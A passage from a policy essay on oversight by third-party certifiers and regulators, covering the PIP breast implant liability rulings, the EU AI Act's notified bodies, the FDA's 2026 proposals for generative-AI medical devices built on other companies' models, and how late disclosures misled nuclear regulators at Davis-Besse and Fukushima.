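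National courts then had to apply it. In *Urteil VII ZR 151/18* (2020), Germany's Federal Court of Justice (Bundesgerichtshof) held that TÜV's contract with PIP gave patients no claim against TÜV. The court left open the possibility of a claim outside contract law, according to *Judgement of the German Federal Court on the liability Notified Bodies* (2020) by the industry association MedTech Europe.

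French appeal courts disagreed. The Paris court held TÜV partly liable in May 2021, finding that some evidence could have led the company to take additional measures from September 2006. TÜV Rheinland objected in *Decision of the Paris Court of Appeal* that this contradicted both the EU court and a ruling by the Versailles appeal court four months earlier. Because of the start date, the Paris court rejected claims from women who had received their implants before 2006.

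In May 2023, France's highest civil court took up the conflict and partly overturned one of the appeal rulings (Cour de cassation, *Arrêt n° 299 FS-B*, 2023). In two further cases in 2024, it accepted that a certifier could be liable if it should have made unannounced inspections, or inspections prompted by the facts, that could have revealed the defect. *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (Bandon-Tourret and Clarac, 2025) summarises these rulings. A notified body therefore owes patients diligence, which in France at least can include unannounced inspections, but it does not guarantee that the device is what the manufacturer says it is.

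The awards to each woman have been modest so far. Reuters' *Court orders Germany's TUV to pay compensation to faulty breast implant victims* (2023) reported that the appeal court in Aix-en-Provence had awarded 13 women an average of €16,555. Compensating 300,000 women at that average would cost about €5 billion, although most will never bring a successful claim. These awards came 13 years after the fraud was discovered, which is too slow to have much influence on how a certifier plans its next audit.

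### The 2017 reform

The Medical Device Regulation (*Regulation (EU) 2017/745 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2017) replaced the European Union's old directive. Mezher (2017) noted in *EU Court of Justice Clarifies Product Liability for Notified Bodies* that the PIP case heavily influenced the revision. Several of the changes resemble what Afssaps had proposed in 2012.

Notified bodies must now visit a manufacturer unannounced at least once every five years and test samples, taken from the finished devices or the production line, against the technical file. This addresses the central failure at PIP, where the implants contained a different gel from the one described in the file. The minimum frequency is a weakness, since it would have required only two visits during PIP's decade of fraud.

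Before a country can appoint a certifier, known as a notified body, experts from the European Commission and other member states help to examine it in a joint assessment. This makes it harder for one lenient authority to let a weak certifier into the whole European market. For certain high-risk devices, including some implants, an independent expert panel may review the certifier's assessment of the clinical evidence. The certifier can depart from the panel's advice but must justify doing so. The regulation also confirms that people may claim compensation for defective devices under EU and national law. According to the reinsurer Gen Re, notified bodies are among the parties that might have to pay, under narrow conditions.

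The European reform concentrated on making certifiers more competent and giving them more to do. The manufacturer still chooses and pays its certifier. Changing that arrangement was part of the package that made auditors in Gujarat more truthful, so the European reform left out a change that may be important.

Certifiers could not keep up with the extra work, because every existing device needed a new certificate and fewer certifiers had passed the stricter vetting. By October 2022 they had received 8,120 applications under the new regulation and issued 1,990 certificates, according to the Commission. In 2023 the EU moved the deadline for older devices from May 2024 to the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the device's risk. Patients kept access to devices that might otherwise have disappeared, but some of those devices stayed on sale longer under certificates from the old system.

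In December 2025 the Commission proposed changes to simplify the regulation, including ending the automatic expiry of certificates after five years and having notified bodies carry out lighter routine surveillance. This would give them more time for new devices. PIP passed its scheduled renewals without difficulty, so the safety of the proposal depends on whether notified bodies use that time to examine products and incident reports.

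### Notified bodies under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires high-risk AI systems to pass a conformity assessment before sale, and it uses notified bodies to assess some of them. It does not use notified bodies for general-purpose models, which the Commission supervises. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) maps which high-risk systems need a notified body, which depends on why the system counts as high-risk.

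The Act lists sensitive uses, such as hiring, education, law enforcement and biometric identification. Providers check their own systems for all of these uses except biometrics. A provider of biometric systems can generally do the same if it fully applies harmonised standards, which European standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Otherwise it needs a notified body.

AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as machinery, lifts and medical devices, follows the procedure in those laws. It counts as high-risk under the AI Act only if it is a safety component or is itself a regulated product, and if the product law requires an outside assessment. Jacobs and colleagues object that adding AI can make a product more dangerous without changing its classification. They also found that medical device law exempts custom-made software from outside assessment, so the AI Act's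 high-risk requirements do not apply to it, even when it guides treatment decisions in which an error could kill.

Berendt, Danos and colleagues (2025), in *Harmonised Standards and Conformity Assessments in the AI Act*, consider the amount of self-assessment the larger problem and call for mandatory independent audits, repeated over a system's life. Two of the nine authors work for TÜV Informationstechnik, a testing company that could expect business from such audits. (Several separate German companies use the name TÜV.) The paper's argument holds for the many systems that no outsider examines. But PIP had an independent auditor for over a decade, so what an audit covers matters at least as much as whether there is one.

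Jacobs and colleagues identify a weakness very close to the one at PIP. Under the Act as adopted, some product procedures let a certifier examine an AI system without examining the organisation behind it, which is inadequate for a system whose behaviour changes over time. The Commission's original proposal for a Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the Act, would have required a review of the provider's quality system but removed the rule requiring checks on the AI system itself. Under some procedures, a certifier could then have approved the organisation without ever testing its product. Jacobs and colleagues want both checks to be mandatory. The PIP case suggests that even both may not be enough. From 2004 PIP held certificates for its quality system and its implant design, but they did not help because nobody compared the approved design with the implants on sale.

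Researchers disagree about how well certifiers will do this work. Sierra (2026), in *Governance by and of Intermediaries in the European Regime of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the regime's credibility depends heavily on notified bodies, although the arrangements for holding them to account are "relatively thin and fragmented". Medzini (2025) is more hopeful. *Understanding Regulatory Intermediaries* compares the rules for medical devices, data protection and AI, and argues that certifiers' familiarity with procedures and organisations can make their assurances more effective than those of a central state authority. However, that conclusion draws on how the intermediaries see their own strengths and weaknesses, and TÜV Rheinland failed to detect PIP's fraud despite being thoroughly familiar with the company. Jacobs and colleagues, who work for Germany's accreditation body, judge the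 competence requirements for certifiers to be largely adequate. These studies examine rules and expectations, and none measures how accurate AI certificates have been.

A certifier of AI could check more easily than TÜV could whether the product in use is the one it tested. Software can compute a short digital fingerprint of a model's files, which changes if the files change. The certifier could compare the fingerprint of the system it tested with that of the system in use, which would be far cheaper than analysing silicone in a laboratory. This works only if the provider has the files, and a provider that reaches another company's model over the internet does not.

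## Medical devices built on another company's language model

The FDA reviews many medical devices itself, while the EU leaves this work largely to private certifiers. FDA reviewers can question the company that wants to sell a device and ask it for more tests. But that company may have built its product on a language model that another company trained, hosts and updates. The model's developer has not applied to the FDA, and the device maker may know little more about the model than the public does.

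On 18 August 2026 the FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for public comment by 19 October. The paper is not draft guidance, and the agency left open whether it has the legal power to do everything the paper describes. Formal guidance may be years away. The FDA issued a similar paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, and the main guidance came years later, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

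### Reviewing the finished device

The FDA starts from the position that it "does not regulate GenAI as such; it regulates medical devices". That wording comes from *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), a close reading by Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies get such devices cleared. The FDA would test the product as patients and doctors will use it, "and not the foundation model standing alone". A foundation model is a general-purpose model that other companies can adapt to their own products. This approach makes sense because the device maker writes the model's instructions, chooses what data it can look up and adds safeguards, so the same model can be safe in one product and dangerous in another.

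The amount of evidence the FDA wants would depend on what the software does and how badly a wrong answer could hurt someone. Software that only provides information generally carries less risk than software that gives instructions or acts by itself. In its examples, the FDA ranks advice about hydrocortisone for poison ivy as low risk and advice about adjusting long-acting insulin as high risk. Adding "talk to your doctor" to an instruction may not lower its risk ranking, as the law firm Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) points out.

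The proposed testing has two stages. In the first, which the FDA calls benchmarking, the device would be given a large number of simulated cases covering up to ten competencies, such as recognising an emergency, staying within the device's purpose and coping with different accents. The second, "clinical confirmation", could mean running the device on past patients' data, running it alongside real care without letting its output influence that care, or in some cases conducting a full clinical study. Anyone grading the answers, or any AI used to grade them, would have to be independent of both the device maker and the model's developer.

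A device maker could do all of this without knowing how the model was trained. But the FDA recognises that device makers may lack information about a model's training, limitations and updates, and it asked for ideas on how to deal with that.

### The UpDoc clearance

UpDoc is a prescription app that helps adults with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. The FDA (2025) cleared it through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The clearance, numbered K253281, came on 23 December 2025, 85 days after the FDA received the application. UpDoc's comparison device was the d-Nav System, an insulin dose calculator into which patients type their readings.

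UpDoc has a "Conversation Service", which patients can talk to or message, and a separate "Clinical Service". Patients report their blood sugar, meals, symptoms and insulin taken, and the software calculates the next dose from a treatment plan that their doctor has set up, including a maximum dose. Innolitics describes this as a fixed protocol inside a conversational interface.

FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists the software requirements, test results, risk analysis and cybersecurity documents that UpDoc filed. UpDoc also filed studies in which patients and clinicians carried out the device's critical tasks, but the summary doesn't give the number of participants or their error rates. UpDoc did no clinical study. Under the framework that the FDA suggested eight months later, insulin advice would rank high for risk, so a similar device might need more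 evidence than UpDoc needed.

Neither the decision summary nor the company's summary, which accompanies the clearance letter, mentions a language model. FDA reviewers saw the full application and may know which model and version UpDoc uses and who supplies it. Public sources also don't make clear whether UpDoc counts as a generative-AI device. Innolitics cites it as proof that a device with a language model can get through the 510(k) process. But after the discussion paper came out, a spokesperson for the FDA's parent department told the trade publication MedTech Dive that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component and no generative-AI device. Perhaps the FDA regards the dose calculator as the device and the conversation as a way to enter data, but its public documents don't confirm this.

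The distinction matters less to a patient, because a correct calculation from a wrong number gives a wrong dose. Suppose a patient reports a reading of 95 and the Conversation Service records 195. UpDoc's default settings limit each dose change to 20%, so a patient on 20 units would go up to at most 24, which is fairly good protection against a single mistake. If the service repeated the mistake, three increases in a row would take the dose to about 35 units, and increases can be as little as three days apart. The doctor's maximum might stop the rise sooner, and so might a patient who noticed the wrong number on the screen.

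Symptom reports are harder to protect in this way. UpDoc locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention if they report a symptom that the treatment plan doesn't cover. This rule is sensible, but it depends on the Conversation Service detecting a symptom in a remark like "I've been a bit wobbly since lunch". The public summaries give no figure for how often it does.

### A confidential file from the model's developer

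The FDA proposed a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File" to learn more about the models inside devices. A master file is a confidential file that a supplier gives to the FDA so that its customers can refer to it in their applications. Brigid Bondoc, a lawyer at Morrison Foerster, compared the idea to master files for drug capsules in comments to MedTech Dive. A company that makes gel capsules may not want to tell drug companies what they are made of, but the FDA needs to know before it can assess a drug that comes in one.

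For a language model, the developer or a company that hosts the model would first have to decide to file. According to Hall Render, the file could describe the model's architecture, where its training data came from, its known limitations and failures, its safeguards, and its results on medical tests, including results for different groups of patients. The filer could also make commitments about updates and state whether logs would be available for an audit. The FDA would keep the file confidential.

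A device maker would then ask the developer for permission to refer to the file. With that permission, the FDA's reviewer could read the file alongside the application, though the device maker might never see it. Several device makers could refer to the same file, so the developer would not have to answer the same questions repeatedly. This would also help reviewers treat similar devices alike. The file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and each device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

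A reviewer could use the file to look for gaps in the device maker's tests. Suppose a developer has recorded that its model follows speech poorly when two people talk at once. If the device maker tested its voice app only in quiet rooms, the reviewer could ask for tests with other people talking. However, the reviewer might not be able to explain why, because the flaw is recorded in the developer's confidential file. The FDA would then know about a danger that the company responsible for the device did not. Drug companies have a similar problem with capsules, though capsules can go wrong in far fewer unexpected ways.

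The reviewer could not easily check the file, which would contain only evidence supplied by the developer. Hall Render describes the FDA receiving information about the model but does not mention access to run it. The reviewer might find a contradiction by comparing the file with the device maker's results, but would probably miss a flaw that the developer had left out unless the device maker happened to find it.

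Another difference from capsules is that a reviewer can learn a lot from a list of ingredients about whether a capsule is poisonous, but almost nothing from a description of a model's architecture about whether it will recognise low blood sugar. "Training data provenance" may not help much more. The more useful parts of the file would be the known failures and the commitments about updates, but a developer might be most reluctant to put these in writing.

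That reluctance could make the proposal fail. A capsule maker that wants to sell to drug companies has a good reason to cooperate with the FDA, but medical devices may be a tiny part of a frontier developer's business. Innolitics reports that the FDA's own question about the files mentions developers' "limited incentive to disclose", but it hopes that developers will see disclosure as a selling point. The FDA had already suggested using the existing master file programme in 2024, when Innolitics consulted it about a device built on a foundation model, according to the agency's minutes.

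### When the developer changes the model

A paper for an FDA advisory committee described foundation models as "intended to change rapidly over time". A device maker might test its product thoroughly in March and find in April that the model gives different answers. An update that improves the model overall could still harm a particular device, for instance by making the model more reluctant to discuss medication.

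The FDA asked how device makers should detect changes to the underlying model, and suggested contracts and technical controls. A contract could require the developer to give notice, which EU law partly requires. Device makers can also ask to stay on a fixed version of the model, which is known as version pinning. A product name is not enough to identify a fixed version, because the developer can replace the model behind it, as Google did with gemini-3.7-flash in October.

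Another option is to keep testing. In 2024 Innolitics suggested repeating a device's tests every night to catch unannounced changes. Suppose a device misses 1% of simulated emergencies and an update raises this to 3%. If the device maker ran 100 new cases each night and investigated whenever the device missed four or more, it would have about a 35% chance of noticing the change on any one night and a 95% chance within a week. It would also have a false alarm about once every 54 nights. That seems manageable, although patients would be using the worse version in the meantime, and the test would catch only the kinds of failure it checked for.

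Once a device maker knows about a change, it has to decide whether to tell the FDA. Under current rules, it needs a new clearance if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which it first judges for itself. For generative AI, the FDA is considering options that range from device makers keeping internal records of a change to getting FDA authorisation before making it, according to Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026).

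A predetermined change control plan describes the changes a device maker may make in the future and the tests those changes must pass. Once the FDA has cleared the plan, the company can make those changes without applying again. UpDoc's plan covers changes to default settings, new insulin products, more dosing features, changes to the app's appearance and languages, and new ways to enter data. The FDA's summary mentions six categories but lists only these five, which do not include replacing or updating a language model.

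UpDoc's company summary describes the dosing changes as an "expansion of existing dosing workflow options". The FDA's summary is more specific, listing carbohydrate counting and sliding scales, in which the dose depends on the current blood sugar reading. A doctor who read only the company's version could easily miss how much the app might change.

The plan requires every changed version to pass all its software tests and to keep the dose calculation deterministic, so the same inputs always give the same dose. This is a reasonable standard for a calculator, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time. A plan for model updates would need to set acceptable error rates instead, and the FDA would have to agree on how many missed emergencies to allow.

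A device maker also cannot describe in advance a change that another company will decide on. It could promise to adopt the developer's next model only if the device passed a fixed set of tests. Innolitics likens these plans to getting tests approved in advance. That would work for many routine updates, but the tests would have been written for the old model's weaknesses, and the new model might have others.

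Even a pinned version lasts only as long as the developer keeps it running. If a developer gave 60 days' notice before retiring a model, a device maker that needed a new clearance would have less time than the 85 days UpDoc's review took. It might get no notice at all, as when Anthropic suspended Fable 5 in June within days of releasing it. Hall Render advises companies to plan for such contingencies. UpDoc could fall back on having patients type in their readings, which the app already allows, but a device that relied on a language model for its medical reasoning might have to stop working.

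### Responses to the consultation

The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to *GenAI*, an article from RAPS, the professional society for regulatory affairs. Commenters disagreed widely about the best approach.

Device makers generally want clear rules but not many new ones. UpDoc's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, praised the paper and told MedTech Dive that without leadership from the FDA, companies would face a patchwork of regulations or a backlash against bad actors. Elad Walach of Aidoc, which is developing generative AI to interpret chest X-rays, called specific guidance helpful but not critical. AdvaMed, the industry's main lobby group, had argued after an earlier FDA meeting that the agency's existing powers were sufficient (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA's regulatory approach to generative AI*). The American College of Radiology disagreed and wanted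 the FDA to update its review pathways.

Model developers spoke partly through business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) drew on feedback from foundation model providers, device makers and health systems. The Chamber supported ranking devices by how independently they operate and how serious their errors would be, and warned that a badly calibrated framework could delay patients' access and discourage investment. But model developers and device makers have different interests in disclosure, and a joint letter is weak evidence of whether any particular developer would file.

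Clinicians worry about being blamed for software they cannot inspect. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that provider groups asked the FDA to hold technology companies responsible for the safety and performance of these devices, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it. This is a strong argument for protecting doctors, but it does not settle how device makers and model developers should share the responsibility, and a device maker that rents its model is not especially well equipped to evaluate it.

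Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, welcomed the FDA's attention to monitoring devices after sale. She thinks vendors should make sure their products keep working, but in her experience "that's not always happening". Generation Patient, a non-profit for young adults with chronic conditions, wants greater oversight of chatbots and AI companions, even those not marketed for health. The FDA's paper would do little about these, because it covers only software that meets the legal definition of a medical device.

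The most contentious idea may be to accept more uncertainty before sale in return for more monitoring afterwards. Innolitics strongly favours this, arguing that a study before sale covers only one version of a model. The FDA is already trying something similar in a pilot called TEMPO, which exempts some companies from authorisation while they collect data from real patients. One of them, Limbic, provides therapy over the phone with an AI voice agent. Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, cautions that the FDA has made this offer for other devices but been reluctant to follow through, and that the monitoring proposals may need new legal powers. Another drawback is that patients would encounter any failures before monitoring caught them.

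### Whether testing the device is enough

If the FDA tests the finished device well, it may not need to know anything about the model, because patients are harmed by what the device does, whatever the reason. Testing the device also means the FDA doesn't have to rely on the model developer's claims. A thorough test by an independent grader would be better evidence than a master file that nobody could check.

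For a device like UpDoc, this argument is mostly convincing. The Conversation Service has a limited job, and the dose calculator restricts the damage it can do. The company could test the service by comparing what patients said in thousands of recorded conversations with what it wrote down, and knowing the model's architecture would add very little.

The argument is weaker for a device that gives open-ended medical advice, because nobody can test every conversation. Even if such a device recognised all of 1,000 simulated emergencies, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 0.3%, or 300 missed emergencies in every 100,000. That estimate assumes that the simulated cases resemble real ones. A developer with millions of users may already know when its model fails, such as when two people talk at once, and could tell testers which situations to check.

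Test scores can also mislead because the model may have seen the questions during training. The FDA lists this problem, called contamination, among the problems with public benchmarks. A device maker can reduce the risk by writing new questions and keeping them secret, but the FDA is also interested in shared benchmarks that would let it compare devices. Questions are more likely to leak as more companies use them, and the model's developer is best placed to find out whether they ended up in the training data.

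The comparison with doctors also fails when the model changes, since a hospital would notice if a different doctor turned up under the same name. At a minimum, the FDA and the device maker need to know which version is running. If several devices use the same model, they may fail together after one update, and reviewers who looked at each device separately might not see the connection.

The FDA could address this last problem without a master file by asking every applicant to name the model and version in its device and to report changes. Applicants usually know the model's name even if they know little else about it. If a developer or a state testing institute then found a serious flaw in a model, the agency would have a list of the affected devices. It could also publish the list, although some companies would probably object to revealing their suppliers.

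## Findings that reached nuclear regulators late: Davis-Besse and Fukushima

Nuclear regulators have powers over plant operators that the FDA lacks over the companies whose language models are used in medical devices. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) keeps inspectors at every operating plant, employs its own engineers and can order an operator to shut a reactor down. But the operator still knows the plant best. At Davis-Besse, a plant on Lake Erie in Ohio, employees knew for years that acid deposits covered part of the reactor's lid, and in 2001 they told the NRC otherwise. In Japan, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could flood its Fukushima Daiichi plant. It gave the regulator the result in March 2011, four days before the plant flooded.

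### Acid on the reactor head

The reactor at Davis-Besse sits in a steel vessel with a bolted lid, called the head, that is about six inches thick. Sixty-nine nozzles pass through the head and guide the control rods, which slow or stop the nuclear reaction. The cooling water contains boric acid, which also helps control the reaction. When this water leaks, it usually turns to steam at once and leaves dry, harmless crystals. But if the acid stays wet, it can eat away as much as four inches of steel a year, according to an industry study from the 1980s.

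A crack along the length of a nozzle mostly causes leaks, but a crack around the nozzle can make it break off and shoot out of the head, leaving a hole through which the reactor loses cooling water. In early 2001 the operator of the Oconee plant in South Carolina found large cracks around nozzles. In August the NRC sent a bulletin to the operators of all 69 reactors of the same general type. The NRC suggested that operators of the 12 reactors most at risk inspect the nozzles by 31 December or explain why they could safely wait.

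FirstEnergy Nuclear Operating Company, which ran Davis-Besse, wanted to wait until it stopped the plant to refuel at the end of March 2002. Stopping earlier would have lengthened the shutdown and increased spending on replacement power. But in the Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* (2006), the company admitted that some employees had known since 1996 that boric acid stayed on the reactor head from one refuelling to the next. They also knew that a steel structure around the nozzles hid some of them from view. For more than a decade, the company had put off a modification that would have improved access, mainly because of the cost.

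*Nuclear Regulation* (2004), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes other signs inside the building. Workers cleaned boric acid out of the air coolers 28 times between late 1998 and May 2001, although the coolers had seldom needed cleaning before. Acid clogged the radiation monitors' filters hundreds of times, and the filters also collected rust. FirstEnergy later acknowledged, in a statement quoted by Nuclear Engineering International, that its staff had noticed all of these problems but had not seen their "collective significance".

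The NRC's inspectors at the plant had noticed most of these signs too. They were not alarmed, partly because the leakage was well within the limit of one gallon per minute for leaks of unknown origin. FirstEnergy later estimated that the nozzle next to the worst damage had leaked 0.025 gallons per minute, or 36 gallons a day. A company official said that in 2000 he had shown one inspector photographs of rust-coloured acid on the reactor head. The inspector did not remember them, but told GAO that they would not have seemed significant at the time.

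From 2000, NRC inspection reports could discuss only issues of more than minor significance, and the signs of leakage disappeared from them. Specialists at headquarters who might have recognised the pattern therefore never saw it. This translation loss occurred inside the regulator, without any involvement by FirstEnergy. In *Agency Response to the Office of Inspector General (OIG) Event Inquiry*, the NRC's Inspector General, Bell (2004), noted that the agency had eventually conceded that its work during the 2000 refuelling showed an "institutional failure".

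### What FirstEnergy told the NRC

FirstEnergy employees sent the NRC five letters in the autumn of 2001 to justify delaying a safety inspection of the Davis-Besse reactor. The company later admitted that four of the letters contained false statements.

| Statement to the NRC | What employees knew |
|---|---|
| Staff inspected the head under the plant's boric acid programme | An engineer wrote in 1996 that staff could not fully carry out the programme's steps, and later approved this letter |
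| Staff inspected the entire head in 1996 | A video of that inspection showed that the small access ports made this impossible |
| Staff cleaned the head in 2000 so that they could inspect it properly in 2002 | The engineer who inspected the head in 2000 knew that substantial deposits remained |
| Staff inspected all but four of the nozzles in 1996 | The 1996 video contradicted this too |

The last statement did further harm because FirstEnergy used it in a risk assessment, which concluded that the reactor could safely run until the spring. The assessment assumed that the 1996 inspection had covered nearly every nozzle, and the engineer who did the inspection vouched for this. Readers of the assessment saw a low probability of an accident, with the false claim about the inspection buried in the assumptions.

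The NRC's staff doubted some of what FirstEnergy told them. They rejected the company's photographs of the reactor head as too poor to justify an exception. They knew that all six other operating reactors from the same manufacturer had cracked nozzles, and on 19 November they wrote to FirstEnergy that Davis-Besse very probably had them too.

### Why the NRC let the reactor run

By then the NRC had drafted an order to shut down Davis-Besse by 31 December. The director of its reactor office wrote that running the plant beyond that date without an inspection was "unacceptable". Around 27 November, a senior NRC manager told FirstEnergy's president about the order and asked what the company could offer instead. The same day, FirstEnergy offered to shut down on 16 February, run the reactor slightly cooler until then, and assign an operator to respond to an accident, among other measures. One NRC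 official dismissed the measures as "window dressing", and the NRC later learned that the operator would have other duties.

The NRC's Inspector General reconstructed the decision in *NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse Regarding Damage to the Reactor Vessel Head* (2002). On 28 November, between 12 and 16 staff members met to consider the offer and voted twice. They first voted on whether to accept it or go ahead with the order, and three people wanted the order. They then voted on whether they expected a nozzle to break off, or some other serious event, before 16 February, and everyone agreed that this was unlikely.

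The second vote changed the question to whether an accident was likely before mid-February. The NRC may act whenever it lacks "reasonable assurance" that a plant is safe, so the operator has to supply that assurance. An engineer without that assurance could still honestly say that an accident was unlikely before mid-February. The Inspector General concluded that the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a problem before it would close a plant. At Davis-Besse, nobody could supply such proof without shutting down the reactor to inspect it.

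The Inspector General also concluded that the NRC allowed the delay in large part to spare FirstEnergy the cost of an early shutdown. The NRC's commissioners rejected this. Their chairman replied in *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse* (Meserve, 2003) that the expert staff had agreed unanimously that the delay was safe, and that inspections had later confirmed their predictions about the cracks. He was right about the cracks, but the staff were unanimous only in the second vote. GAO could not determine the motive because the staff had kept no record of the meeting and the NRC did not explain its decision in writing for a year.

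The NRC did have a risk estimate of its own. It put the chance of a nozzle failing and causing a serious loss of cooling water at 1 in 50 per year. FirstEnergy supplied the chance that such an accident would damage the reactor core, about 1 in 370. Multiplying the two gives an added risk of core damage of about 1 in 18,500 per year. For the seven extra weeks, the NRC arrived at 1 in 200,000. (Simply scaling the yearly figure gives something closer to 1 in 140,000.)

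GAO compared these numbers with the NRC's guidance. The NRC would not normally approve a licence change that raised a plant's yearly risk by more than 1 in 100,000, and this estimate was over five times as high. For temporarily relaxing a plant's technical rules, the suggested limit was 1 in 2 million, and the seven-week figure was ten times that. NRC officials answered that the situation was temporary and that they had accepted much higher risks at other plants. GAO's consultants thought the estimate was too low because it ignored corrosion, and that its margin of error was probably so wide that the estimate was nearly useless.

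FirstEnergy's false statements in its letters may have influenced the NRC's decision by lowering its estimate of the risk, since the staff had argued over how much credit to give the company for past inspections. If the letters had been honest, the NRC would probably have issued the shutdown order. But the staff had drafted the order despite the letters, and the NRC had enough evidence to refuse the risk it accepted, which was ten times its own suggested limit.

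### What the inspection found

The inspection in February and March 2002 found 24 cracks in five nozzles. Only one ran around a nozzle, and it was about an inch long. Beside another crack, acid had eaten a pineapple-sized hole through the steel, leaving only a stainless steel lining less than a third of an inch thick to hold back the reactor's water. The lining was not designed to hold pressure, and it had begun to bulge and crack.

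In 2004 the NRC made a preliminary estimate that the reactor could have run for another 2 to 13 months before the head failed. At the low end of that range, the head would have failed in mid-April 2002, about two weeks after the shutdown date FirstEnergy had first wanted.

The NRC's bulletin had been about cracks, and its staff were not looking for a hole. According to *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry and the NRC had considered severe corrosion of a reactor head in 1993 and judged it unlikely, because they expected somebody to notice the leak first. Meserve therefore thought it unfair to judge the decision about cracks by what came out later. That is a reasonable defence of the staff who voted, but a weaker one of the NRC as a whole, because its inspectors had seen the rust and the acid.

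Repairs and replacement power had cost FirstEnergy about $640 million by the time the plant restarted in 2004. The company also paid a $5.45 million fine, which the NRC (2006) called the largest in its history, and $28 million under the criminal settlement. The Department of Justice's *Firstenergy Nuclear Operating Company to Pay $28 Million* (2006) explains that the settlement amount reflected the revenue FirstEnergy had gained by delaying the inspection. Prosecutors charged two former employees and a contractor with making false statements. Juries convicted the employees and acquitted the contractor.

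The Toledo Blade's *FirstEnergy to pay $28 million fine for lying* (2006) reports that nobody at the NRC was disciplined. A senior NRC official saw no need for discipline because FirstEnergy "was not forthright with us". That explains the letters, but it leaves nobody accountable for the vote or the missing records.

### TEPCO's estimate of 15.7 metres

TEPCO's finding was easier to put off because it was a calculation about something that had not happened yet. In 2002 a Japanese government panel on earthquakes concluded that a large tsunami-generating earthquake could strike anywhere along the trench off the country's north-east coast, including the stretch off Fukushima, which had no record of one. In 2006 the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), which then regulated nuclear plants, told operators to recheck their sites against new earthquake guidelines.

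For this review, a TEPCO subsidiary applied a model of the earthquake that caused the 1896 Sanriku tsunami to the sea off Fukushima, farther south. In March 2008 it calculated that water could reach 15.7 metres at the southern end of the Fukushima Daiichi site. The main reactor buildings stood on ground 10 metres above sea level, and TEPCO had planned for a tsunami of 5.7 metres.

In June, engineers took the result to Sakae Muto, then deputy head of TEPCO's nuclear division. They told him a sea wall would cost tens of billions of yen and take about four years to build. On 31 July, Muto decided to ask the Japan Society of Civil Engineers to study how to model such earthquakes. The society had expertise, but the power companies funded its tsunami research and their employees sat on its tsunami committee. TEPCO kept its existing design figure until the society finished the study.

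NISA asked TEPCO about tsunamis in 2009 because of new research on an earthquake in the year 869. TEPCO gave it estimates of roughly 8 to 9 metres based on that earthquake, but did not mention its estimate of 15.7 metres. TEPCO reported the higher figure on 7 March 2011. Four days later, a magnitude 9 earthquake sent a tsunami over the site, where the water reached about 15 metres in places. The flooding knocked out nearly all of the plant's power, and three reactors melted down.

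### The parliamentary commission

Japan's parliament appointed an independent commission, which reported in July 2012 after 900 hours of hearings. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *A manmade accident*, the commission found that the relationship between NISA and TEPCO before the accident amounted to "regulatory capture". In its summary, reproduced in beSpacific's *Report*, it blamed "collusion between the government, the regulators and TEPCO" and traced the root causes to organisations and rules that supported bad reasons for decisions, rather than to any individual's competence.

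The commission disagreed with TEPCO's claim that nobody could have foreseen the earthquake and tsunami. It wrote that regulators and TEPCO's management had "deliberately postponed" decisions despite several chances to act, as Common Dreams' *Fukushima Nuclear Disaster 'Clearly Man-Made', says Parliamentary Panel* (2012) reported. The commission also found that NISA and TEPCO had known since 2006 that a tsunami reaching the level of the site could cut off all its electricity.

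That last finding suggests that TEPCO was not solely to blame for the late report. NISA already knew what would happen if water reached 10 metres, yet it did not press TEPCO on how likely that was, and it let the company's final report on the review slip for years. NISA belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power. The United States had given up a similar arrangement in 1975, when the NRC took over from an agency that had both promoted and regulated the industry (Schaefer, 2002, *Regulating the NRC*). Japan replaced NISA with a new regulator in 2012 and later merged the state's technical safety body into it.

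### Whether the estimate was good enough

TEPCO's former executives argued that the science behind the 15.7-metre estimate was in dispute, which was a serious defence. The government panel had expressed low confidence in parts of its own 2002 assessment, and the government's disaster council had not used the assessment for the coast off Fukushima. A good engineer who gets a startling result from a contested assumption would normally ask for a second opinion. The estimate also came close to the real height partly by luck, because the 2011 earthquake was far larger than the one in the model.

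The estimate mattered even if it was inaccurate, because a wave five metres lower would still have reached the buildings. While the experts went on arguing, TEPCO could have made doors watertight or moved emergency power equipment uphill for much less than the price of a sea wall.

Japanese courts have mostly sided with the executives and the state. In 2019 the Tokyo District Court acquitted Muto and two other former executives of criminal negligence, finding that the 2002 assessment was not reliable enough to have obliged them to stop the plant. The Supreme Court finalized the acquittals of Muto and one of the others in March 2025; the third man had died. In a separate case in June 2022, the Supreme Court held, with one of four judges dissenting, that the state did not owe residents damages. The majority reasoned that the tsunami was so much larger than the estimate that it would probably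 have flooded the plant even if the government had ordered a sea wall based on that estimate.

A month later, in a case brought by shareholders, the Tokyo District Court ordered four former executives to pay the company about 13 trillion yen. The Tokyo High Court overturned that judgment in June 2025, again because it did not think the executives could have foreseen the disaster. Japanese law requires nuclear operators, including TEPCO, to compensate victims whether or not they were negligent.

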